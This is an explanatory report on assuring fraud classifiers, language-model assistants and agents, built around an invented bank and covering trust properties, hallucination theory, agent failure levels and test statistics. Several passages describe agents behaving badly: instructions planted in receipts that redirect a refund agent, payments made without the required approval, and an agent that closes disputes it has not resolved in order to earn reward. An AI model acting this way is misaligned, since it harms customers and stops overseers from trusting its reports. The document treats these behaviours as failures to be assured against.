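# Assuring classical machine learning, foundation models and AI agents: trust properties, failures and evidence

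## Three kinds of AI system and what it means to assure them

To assure a system is to produce justified confidence that a stated system meets a stated claim under stated conditions. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and medical devices. It is harder for machine learning because the software's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote down. Many of the usual methods were developed for classical machine learning, which here means supervised models trained on labelled examples to map an input to a label, a score or a forecast. Two other kinds of system are now in wide use. A large language model generates open-ended text in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, memory and permissions, which acts over several steps.

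Suppose a bank runs all three kinds of system. A fraud classifier scores every card payment as it comes in, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. An assistant answers customers' written questions about fees, lost cards and disputed charges. A refund agent handles the disputes themselves. It looks up the payment, compares the case with the bank's refund policy, and either refunds the customer or passes the case to an employee. What would justify the bank in relying on each of them?

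The example is invented but realistic. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers payments, fraud detection and customer service. OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The regulator's existing principles for model risk apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, while the new framework mainly covers those that are. This separates the bank's classifier from the other two systems. The framework sets no new requirements, but *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, identifies payment agents and systems that release fraud holds as uses that examiners may look at more closely.

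### A function, a distribution and a deployment

Once training ends, a supervised model is a function $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs. The bank's classifier takes the amount, the merchant, the time, the place and a summary of the card's recent use, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The same inputs normally give the same score until someone changes the model. Checking it is simple in principle, because each payment has a right answer that somebody usually learns in the end: the cardholder reports the charge as fraud or lets it stand. The bank can set scores against outcomes for a million past payments and count the errors. (In practice there are gaps. When the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest.)

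A language model gives a probability distribution over texts. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (words or pieces of words),

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Software around the model usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two customers who ask the assistant the same question may therefore get different answers. The operator can reduce this variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable token, but a small change in the wording of a question can still change the answer.

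Outputs are also harder to check, because there is often no single right text to compare them with. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that valid outputs can look quite different but mean the same thing, which makes automatic grading difficult. Either a person has to judge the answer or another model has to grade it, and that model may have its own errors and biases. A person can only judge the assistant's answer about foreign-transaction fees if they know what the fees are.

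A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models are foundation models for text, and others handle images, speech or protein sequences. Language models are the main case here because the agents discussed run on them.

For an agent, the thing to assess is larger than any model. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines it as a deployment

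$$\Sigma = (M, P, S, T, \Pi, E).$$

$M$ is the language model with its inference settings, and $P$ is the prompt. $S$ is the set of policy and procedure documents, which at the bank are the refund rules. $T$ is the set of tools, such as a payment lookup and a function that sends money. $\Pi$ is the permissions, such as a limit of $500 per refund. $E$ is the environment, which Huang takes to include the users and the mix of tasks. A deployment produces runs, and the record of a run is its trajectory, the sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Changing any of the six components may change the runs.

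There is more evidence to check for the refund agent than for the assistant, since the trajectory shows each step and the customer's account shows the result. But Huang distinguishes actions the agent proposes from actions the surrounding software carries out, and what the records showed during the run from what was true. Both distinctions limit what this evidence can establish. If the payment system lists a charge as already refunded when the refund failed, the trajectory of a wrongly refused refund can look correct.

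According to El Filali and Bedar, an evaluator often asks whether a model's output is correct, but has to ask whether an agent behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. An agent that succeeds once and then fails occasionally may be unacceptable even if its average performance looks strong. I would not push the contrast too far, since a bank also cares about how its classifier behaves over time, but they are right about where agents require extra work.

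These three kinds do not cover every AI system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds systems that combine prediction with physical control, such as self-driving cars, and multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work to each other.

### The kinds nest

An agent contains a language model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. The scaffold, also called a harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Larger systems may include several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

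A language model can also be used as a classifier. El Filali and Bedar describe a method for multiple-choice tests in which the evaluator reads the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer and takes the most probable one, rather than letting the model write an answer. The bank could put a description of a payment in the prompt and compare the probabilities of "fraud" and "honest". It would then have a function from inputs to labels, which it could test against past payments as it does the existing classifier. The result would apply only to that prompt and those two labels, and not to the text the same model writes for customers.

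Nesting also works in the other direction. The refund agent might call the fraud classifier as one of its tools, and could then base a refund decision on a wrong score. Good evidence for each part is not always good evidence for the whole system. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no component seems to have failed when examined alone.

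The same model can need quite different assurance depending on where it is deployed and what actions it can initiate. The OCC similarly says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude people have toward a system. A customer who accepts the assistant's answer about a fee without checking it trusts the assistant, perhaps because it writes well, but that trust is not evidence that the answer is right. Trustworthiness means the properties that would justify relying on the system. People can trust a system that lacks these properties or refuse to use one that has them.

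Some philosophers object to calling AI systems "trustworthy". They argue that only something with motives or goodwill can deserve trust, so with software we should speak of trusting the people and institutions behind it. Others reply that reliability, together with features such as fairness and transparency, is enough for a workable notion of trustworthiness. This dispute makes little difference to assurance, because the bank needs to know what it can rely on the refund agent to do on either view.

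Assurance is the work of finding out whether a system has the properties we want, and of being able to show this to someone else. A system can have those properties without anyone being in a position to know it. Testing is a large part of this work, and El Filali and Bedar separate it from risk assessment. In risk assessment, an organisation decides which harms matter, how likely and severe they are, and which it will accept. In testing, it checks whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions. Without the risk assessment, nobody knows what a test score needs to be good enough for. The OCC uses "assurance" more narrowly, for evidence that the controls around a system continue to operate effectively.

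The best-known American list of what makes an AI system trustworthy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk management framework, names seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions.
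- Safe: under defined conditions the system does not put people's lives or health, property or the environment in danger.
- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands or recovers from attacks and unexpected changes.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get suitable information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
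- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for the purpose at hand.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity and confidentiality, and people keep control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible look for harmful bias and discrimination and reduce them, whether the source is the data, an institution's habits or human judgment.

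NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is still the current edition. NIST says it is revising the framework, but it had not published a successor by late November 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so the list's wording on fairness is probably the most likely to change.

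NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as related to all of them. It warns that the characteristics can conflict. A privacy technique may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, for example. The framework gives no rule for resolving such conflicts and sets no thresholds, leaving the choice of metrics and cut-offs to human judgment in context. The list is therefore a reasonable way to organize a search for problems, but a poor basis for deciding whether to switch the refund agent on. It also has no separate entry for whether a system stays within its authority. That omission matters a great deal for software that can send money, though hardly at all for a classifier that only returns a score.

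### The parts of a claim

"The refund agent is reliable" is too vague to support or refute. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specified operational envelope (the operating conditions) and documented evidence. They add that the evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use, which makes the named version a fourth part. For the invented bank, claims about the three systems might have these parts:

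| | Fraud classifier | Assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model file, input processing, blocking threshold | Language model and settings, prompt, help pages it draws on | Language model and settings, prompt, refund policy, tools, permissions |
| Failure | Fraud let through; honest payment blocked | False statement about the bank's terms; another customer's data disclosed | Refund paid against policy; refund due but refused; required check skipped |
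| Operating conditions | Card payments in the home market, with the present mix of merchants | Customers who write in English about personal accounts | Disputes under $500, some from people trying to cheat |
| Evidence | Scores set against later fraud reports | Answers that trained staff graded against the bank's terms | Whole trajectories, and the state of the account after each |

The definition of failure matters more than it seems to. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time but useless. The bank therefore has to set separate limits on missed fraud and blocked honest payments. For the assistant, someone has to decide whether "I don't know, let me pass you to a colleague" counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when the system lacks support for an answer, but a bank that bought the assistant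 to shorten its phone queues may count it as a failure.

For the agent, the definition has to cover how the work was done as well as the outcome. Huang describes a run from a simulated telecom help desk in which the agent reads that the contract on a phone line has ended but restores the line anyway. The run is scored as a success because the scoring covers only the outcome. Whether it is a failure depends on whether the claim includes the rule against restoring such a line.

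Operating conditions cover the system's intended users and inputs, the tools it depends on, the changes its operators expect, and any attacks it should withstand. They also determine what kind of claim is being made about the system. "The agent never pays more than $500" is a claim about every possible run of the deployment. "The agent settles 95% of disputes correctly" is a claim about a particular mix of disputes, and Huang notes that a collection of recorded runs does not by itself specify that mix. A test on a thousand disputes can support the second claim if they resemble the ones customers bring. A single overpayment in the test would refute the first claim, but no number of runs without one would prove it. To prove it, the bank would want something like an execution gate, a check outside the model that refuses any payment over $500.

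Operators most easily lose track of the version. The classifier's version is fairly stable because the bank decides when to retrain it. The refund agent has many more components that can change, and the bank controls only some of them. A vendor may update the language model, or a colleague in another department may reword the refund policy. Pan and colleagues ask for a record of every such change and a new test of whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's account of the OCC's framework, similarly says that validation at a single point in time may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications change how a system behaves.

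Retesting only what a change affects is sensible for ordinary software, where engineers can often trace which functions depend on which, but it is much harder with a language model. One new sentence in the prompt could change how the agent handles unrelated cases, and nobody can predict which ones. The bank must then either repeat most of its tests after each small edit or accept that some of its evidence describes a system it no longer runs.

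## How trust properties and failures differ between the three

What the bank should count as a failure depends on the property it is assessing. A refund agent that pays the right people but sends their account details to an outside search service may be reliable, but it violates their privacy. The seven properties below overlap with NIST's list. What the bank has to measure for them depends on whether the system's output is a score, a text or an action.

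### Seven properties, three systems

Reliability means much the same here as in NIST's list. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from robustness, which is acceptable behaviour when conditions get worse. For the classifier, worse conditions are mostly unfamiliar payments and missing fields. The refund agent may also face failing tools or late records, and its early mistakes can build up over a long task.

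The same survey defines safety, for an agent, as the extent to which its actions stay within operational, physical, legal and procedural limits. That includes staying within its authority. The classifier takes no actions, so its safety depends on what the bank does with the score. How often an agent breaks a limit is only part of the matter. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

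and note that severity is often heavy-tailed for agents: most violations do little harm and a few do a great deal. Suppose the agent overpays by $20 in one dispute out of 100, and once in 50,000 disputes sends a file of customer records to a stranger, at a cost of $1 million. The overpayments cost 20 cents per dispute on average and the leaks cost $20. A test on 1,000 disputes would still miss the leak about 98% of the time.

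A system is secure if the claims made about it still hold when someone attacks it. A fraudster can shape payments to get low fraud scores, and a dishonest customer can argue with the assistant. Someone can attack the refund agent without contacting the bank, by hiding text in a merchant's receipt that the agent reads when it looks up the dispute. Privacy concerns what a system reveals about people, and an agent has more ways to reveal it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent passing personal data to a third party's search tool.

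Fairness probably changes the most. For the classifier, the bank can compare error rates by measuring the share of honest payments it blocked in each group of customers. For the assistant, error rates would miss part of the problem, because two answers about a fee can both be accurate while only one mentions that the customer may ask the bank to waive it. To find such differences, the bank would have to send the same question many times under different names or in different dialects and compare the answers. For the refund agent, it would compare actions in matched disputes, including how much proof the agent required before it paid.

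Accountability means that someone can reconstruct a decision and say who is responsible for it. This is harder with agents because, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out, an outcome often comes from several models, tools, policies and people together.

| Property | Fraud classifier | Assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Missed fraud and blocked honest payments | Share of false answers, with each question asked several times | Share of disputes handled correctly on all of $k$ attempts (pass^k) |
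| Robustness | Error rates on new merchants or incomplete data | Change in answers when customers rephrase | Results when a lookup times out or returns an old record |
| Safety | Harm from the rule that blocks payments | Harm to customers who follow a wrong answer | Frequency and cost of actions outside policy or authority |
| Security | Fraud that criminals can get below the threshold | Success of attempts to extract data or false promises | Success of instructions planted in messages and receipts |
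| Privacy | Whether scores reveal whose records were in the training data | Personal data in generated text | Personal data in tool calls, memory and messages |
| Fairness | Error rates by group | Differences in text for the same question | Differences in refunds, delays and demands for proof |
| Accountability | Record of model version, inputs and threshold | Record of prompt, help pages used and answer | Record of every tool call, approval and policy version |

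For systems that act, Pan and colleagues add recoverability, which means how quickly the operator notices a failure and whether the operator can undo it. The bank can unblock a payment in minutes, but it may never get back money that the agent sent to a fraudster.

Surveys of agents often leave out fairness. It is not among the five dimensions that Al-Refai and colleagues use or the six that Pan and colleagues use, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses it only as context. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) does include it in a list of six. Omitting fairness makes some sense for an agent that balances a power grid, but much less for one that decides which customers get refunds.

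### Shortcuts and changed data

A supervised model learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the labels, including coincidences. Suppose most of the fraud in the bank's training year went through one ticket-selling site. The classifier can reduce its training error by giving every payment to that site a high score, without learning anything about how thieves use stolen cards. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut. A test on other payments from the same year would not expose it, because the coincidence holds there too.

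The shortcut fails when the data change, which can happen in two ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the label does not. For example, more customers travel, so the classifier sees more foreign payments. In concept drift, the relation changes, as when the thieves leave the ticket site and payments that were once suspicious are now mostly honest. The bank can spot covariate shift from the payments alone, but it may need weeks of fraud reports to notice concept drift, since the payments can look the same as before. Pan and colleagues therefore list falling performance on stable inputs as a warning sign. Fraud is especially hard because the thieves change their behaviour partly in response to the classifier.

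### Why language models make things up

The best-known failure of language models is hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that training creates such errors and that the usual way of grading models preserves them.

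The argument about training concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. They do it by turning generation into a classification problem. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid ($V$) and some false ($E$). Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random. Then use the language model as a classifier: it counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. The result is

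$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model assigns to the texts it classifies as valid with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model cannot tell real birthdays from invented ones, it gets close to half the test wrong, and the bound puts $\text{err}$ for birthday statements near 100%.

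The theory also predicts which facts a model is more likely to get wrong. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear often. By the same reasoning, the bank's assistant is more likely to invent the fee on an account that closed to new customers years ago than the fee on the standard account, unless the software gives it the right help page.

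A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so later training could in principle remove the problem. It would do so by breaking the calibration that pretraining produces. The obstacle, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains $p$ on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing gains $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

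$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers more than three quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. The paper also tests four leading models from late 2025 with the scoring rule stated in the question. The models abstained more when abstaining earned more credit, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This result complicates the explanation that incentives cause hallucinations, because a model that responded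 only to the stated score would have abstained more often. Either the habit of guessing persists or the models overestimate what they know.

The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the claim about grading has had less direct testing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 account names both inability and incentive as causes without separating them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of changing the incentive by giving models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This supports the incentive account, but the results come from mathematics problems and may not carry over to questions about bank fees.

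Models also differ widely in how often they make up answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA". The share of names for which a model made up an answer ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano did best, ahead of the larger GPT-5, so abstaining does not seem to require the biggest model. The bank therefore has to test the model it uses, because knowing that language models hallucinate in general is of little help.

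Whether hallucination can be eliminated may depend on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 work, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. These claims may be compatible, because the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, which would seem to include "I don't know".

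*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists outdated and contradictory training data among the possible causes of false statements other than guessing. If the assistant quotes last year's fee because thousands of web pages still show it, rewarding abstention will not help, since the training data strongly supports the wrong answer. Training on human ratings may also cause false statements, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

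Two other failures, inconsistent answers to reworded questions and leaks of training data, come from the same mechanism. Rewording a question should matter much more when many wrong answers share the probability than when one answer has nearly all of it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Pretraining also rewards the model for giving its training text high probability. If that text contains a name followed by a phone number, the number can become the most likely continuation of the name, and an attacker who supplies the name may get the number. Preventing such leaks is in tension with preventing hallucination, since a model that only recited accurate training text would never state a falsehood.

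### How agents go wrong

An agent can make all of these mistakes and then act on them. It chooses tools by generating text based on the tool descriptions in its prompt, so a vague description or a change in a tool's format can lead it to call the wrong one. It may act on a note in memory that is no longer true. Pan and colleagues trace such failures to memory stores that neither expire old notes nor resolve conflicts between notes. An agent may also exceed its authority when the written procedure is ambiguous and its permissions are wider than the task requires.

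Planted instructions, by contrast, succeed because current models do not reliably tell which text they should obey. Ordinary software can keep data and commands apart. A well-built database interface, for example, stores whatever a customer types and never runs it as a command. In an agent, as Mostafavi explains, the bank's instructions, the customer's message and the text of a receipt all reach the model as natural language. Researchers have used planted instructions to redirect agents in tests.

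Small errors also add up. If an agent's run has 20 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 82% of the time. The real success rate can be higher, because the agent may notice and repair a mistake, or lower, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

Adding agents does not necessarily help. An agent that brings no new information only reprocesses what it received, and may drop an important detail when it summarises. Pan and colleagues also warn that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so they should not be treated as independent. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad refunds and their errors are independent, 1% of bad refunds get past both, but if the reviewers are two copies of one model, that share could be nearly 10%.

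### One wrong refund at four levels

Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise. Suppose a customer disputes a $420 hotel charge that the hotel has already refunded. Under the bank's policy, the agent must look for a merchant refund in two separate records and get an employee's approval for any payment above $300. Its technical permission goes up to $500, however, and it pays the $420.

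- **Level 1, technical component.** A model, a data source or a piece of infrastructure fails in the ordinary sense. Here the payment lookup returns yesterday's record, which does not show the hotel's refund. Hallucination, drift and miscalibration belong at this level too.
- **Level 2, operational loop.** The agent's cycle of observing, planning and acting goes wrong even if each output looks plausible. The agent skips the second record because an old note in its memory states that this hotel never gives refunds.
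- **Level 3, agentic conduct.** The agent's actions break rules on authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight. It pays $420 without approval.
- **Level 4, network and governance.** The arrangement of agents and people lets the failure through. A second agent reviews the payment, but it runs on the same model and sees only the summary "no merchant refund found". No employee has the job of sampling approved refunds, so the same thing goes on for weeks.

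Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Level 2 concerns whether the agent carried out its checks and stopping rules, while Level 3 concerns whether the resulting action stayed within its authority. If the hotel had not refunded the customer, the payment would have been correct but still a Level 3 failure. If both records had been out of date and an employee had approved the payment, the refund would have been wrong through no fault of the agent.

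Each level needs its own repair. The bank can refresh the lookup, add a validator that stops the run until the agent has made both checks, install an execution gate at $300, and give the reviewer the original records. Any one of these repairs might have stopped this payment, so a bank that repairs the first fault it finds could see the problem disappear while the other three faults remain.

Two analysts could classify the same incident differently under this scheme, because Pan and colleagues assign several failures to more than one level. The scheme also starts from single failures, so it can miss patterns. If the agent demands more proof from customers who write in a certain dialect, each trajectory may look acceptable, and the bank will see the pattern only by comparing thousands of them.

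### Sorting by harm instead of origin

Syed and colleagues group agents' failures under five kinds of trust: safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance. These categories do not match the four levels in several places. Syed and colleagues classify a failure that spreads through connected systems as a safety failure, whereas Pan and colleagues put it at Level 4 because the cause lies in how the agents are connected. Syed and colleagues file contaminated memory under privacy, and their example is an agent that recalls one user's health data in a later session. Pan and colleagues are concerned instead with stale or planted notes in memory that lead to wrong actions. A bank that used only the privacy heading could check its agent's memory for leaked customer data and overlook the false note about the hotel.

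The larger disagreement is about goals. Syed and colleagues have an alignment category for agents that pursue something other than what their operators intended, such as one that marks a task complete without solving it. Pan and colleagues have no separate level for this and would look at the skipped check or the dishonest report. Suppose the refund agent's training rewarded closed cases, and the agent now closes disputes it has not resolved. Only the alignment category points to the reward as the cause. A gate could block some of the false closures, but the agent would probably find others until somebody changed the reward.

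The four levels seem more useful after an incident, when engineers need to know what to repair, while the five headings seem more useful beforehand, to check that the requirements are complete. Neither scheme shows how common any failure is. Syed and colleagues based their severity ratings on their own judgment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that researchers inserted.

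### Inherited and new failures

Some failures of foundation models and agents have the same causes as failures of classical machine learning. Kalai and colleagues trace false statements by language models to errors in yes-or-no classification, so the familiar causes of misclassification, such as too few examples or a model of the wrong form, also cause hallucination. Misdirected goals in agents resemble shortcuts in classifiers because both arise when training rewards a proxy that correlates with the real target during training but not in use.

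Agents inherit other failures, which do more damage in an agent. Qi and colleagues point out that planted instructions can make a chat system produce misleading text. The same attack on an agent with tools can run code or send out private data. If a chat system makes a false statement about a refund, the customer can check it, but an agent may have paid the refund before anyone reads the statement.

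The failures new to agents depend on parts that classical models and foundation models lack. An agent with memory can act on a stale note, one with permissions can exceed its authority, and one that hands work to another agent can lose a detail in the handoff. These failures are new to machine learning, but banks have long had clerks who skip checks and supervisors who approve work without reading it. Pan and colleagues accordingly recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted software account. The comparison with staff works least well for planted instructions. An agent might obey "refund this customer twice" printed on a hotel receipt. Clerks do fall for forged emails, but they would be unlikely to mistake that text for an order from the bank.

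## Held-out tests of supervised models

The bank's fraud classifier is the easiest of its three systems to test, because the bank eventually learns whether most payments were legitimate or fraudulent. The usual method is a held-out test. The bank keeps some past payments out of the training data, runs the finished classifier on them and counts the errors. If the classifier gets 1% of them wrong, the bank expects it to get about 1% of future payments wrong.

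The argument for this comes from sampling and requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier errs on a payment drawn at random from those it will process in use. If the bank draws $n$ such payments independently, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$, so for large $n$ the observed error rate is close to $p$. With 10,000 test cases, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the observed rate. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes this step from test set to future data as the assumption behind essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning.

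The inference fails if the test cases are not independent draws from the population of use. Fifty payments made with one stolen card in an afternoon are closer to one independent case than to fifty. The inference also fails if the bank uses the test to choose the model. Suppose the bank tries 20 versions of the classifier on 300 payments, and each version has a true error rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of making no errors, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so on average one of the 20 will make none. The bank also needs correct labels for the test cases. If a customer never notices a small fraudulent charge, the test data will list it as honest.

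### What a clean test supports

Suppose a model makes no errors on $n$ independent cases. Its true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will often pass a short test. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

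If a model makes no errors on 3,000 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a result with no errors would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A single error in the 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

This bound is good enough for many purposes, but it shrinks slowly. The refund agent described earlier leaked customer records once in 50,000 disputes. To support a claim that leaks are rarer than that, the bank would need 150,000 disputes in a row without a leak, all handled by the same version of the agent.

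Safety engineers often need much lower failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual target for computers that control physical systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion test cases without a failure. If each case is an hour of flight, that is about 340,000 years of flying.

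Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for life-critical software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures engineers find and fix during development, do not remove the need for excessive testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same limit. It adds that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

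A shorter test can be enough if engineers have other reasons to think that failures are rare, but the argument then depends mostly on those reasons. For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby want a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would place simpler, well-understood guards around the learned component. The fraud classifier doesn't need a one-in-a-billion claim, because the bank expects it to make errors every day and an ordinary test can measure how many.

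### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a poor measure of those errors when fraud is rare. Suppose the bank tests the classifier on a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, with these results:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Let through | 200 | 995,800 | 996,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

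The classifier labels 996,600 payments correctly, so its accuracy is 99.66%. This is slightly below the 99.9% accuracy of the useless classifier described earlier, which never flags anything.

Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier blocks:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{800}{4{,}000} = 20\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 80\%.$$

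If the bank lowers the threshold for flagging fraud, it usually catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. Raising the threshold usually has the opposite effect.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If a vendor tests the same classifier on a sample that is half fraud and half honest payments, the classifier still catches 80% of the fraud and blocks about 0.32% of honest payments, but its precision is now 99.6%. The vendor could report this figure truthfully, yet at the bank four out of five blocked payments would be honest.

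Because fraud is rare, recall is also hard to measure. A random sample of 3,000 payments contains about three frauds, so even catching all of them would give the bank almost no evidence about how often the classifier misses fraud. By the 3/n bound, the bank needs at least 300 frauds with no misses to claim that the classifier misses less than 1% of fraud, and finding that many would take roughly 300,000 random payments. The bank can save effort by collecting extra fraud cases to measure recall, but it must then estimate precision using the real share of fraud.

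### Calibration

The bank may want to read the classifier's score as a probability. If so, about 30% of payments scored near 0.30 should turn out to be fraudulent. A classifier for which this holds at every score is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier falls short. The tester sorts cases into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score $s_b$ and the observed share of fraud $o_b$, and averages the gaps weighted by the number of cases:

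$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - s_b|.$$

For the 4,000 blocked payments, the calculation might look like this:

| Average score | Payments | Frauds | Observed share | Gap | Payments × gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,500 | 150 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last column adds up to 200, so the ECE is 200/4,000 = 0.05, which means the score is off by five percentage points on average. The ECE does not show the direction of the errors. Here, payments scored 0.70 are riskier than the score implies, while those scored 0.90 are less risky.

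ECE has the same weakness as accuracy when fraud is rare. If the bank included all million payments, and the 996,000 it let through happened to be calibrated as one bin, the ECE would fall to 0.0002 without any change in the classifier. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful either. One that gave every payment a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated in this test, but it couldn't tell fraud from honest spending. (Conformal prediction uses held-out data differently, to build sets of possible labels that contain the right one at a chosen rate.)

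### A new test from the same source

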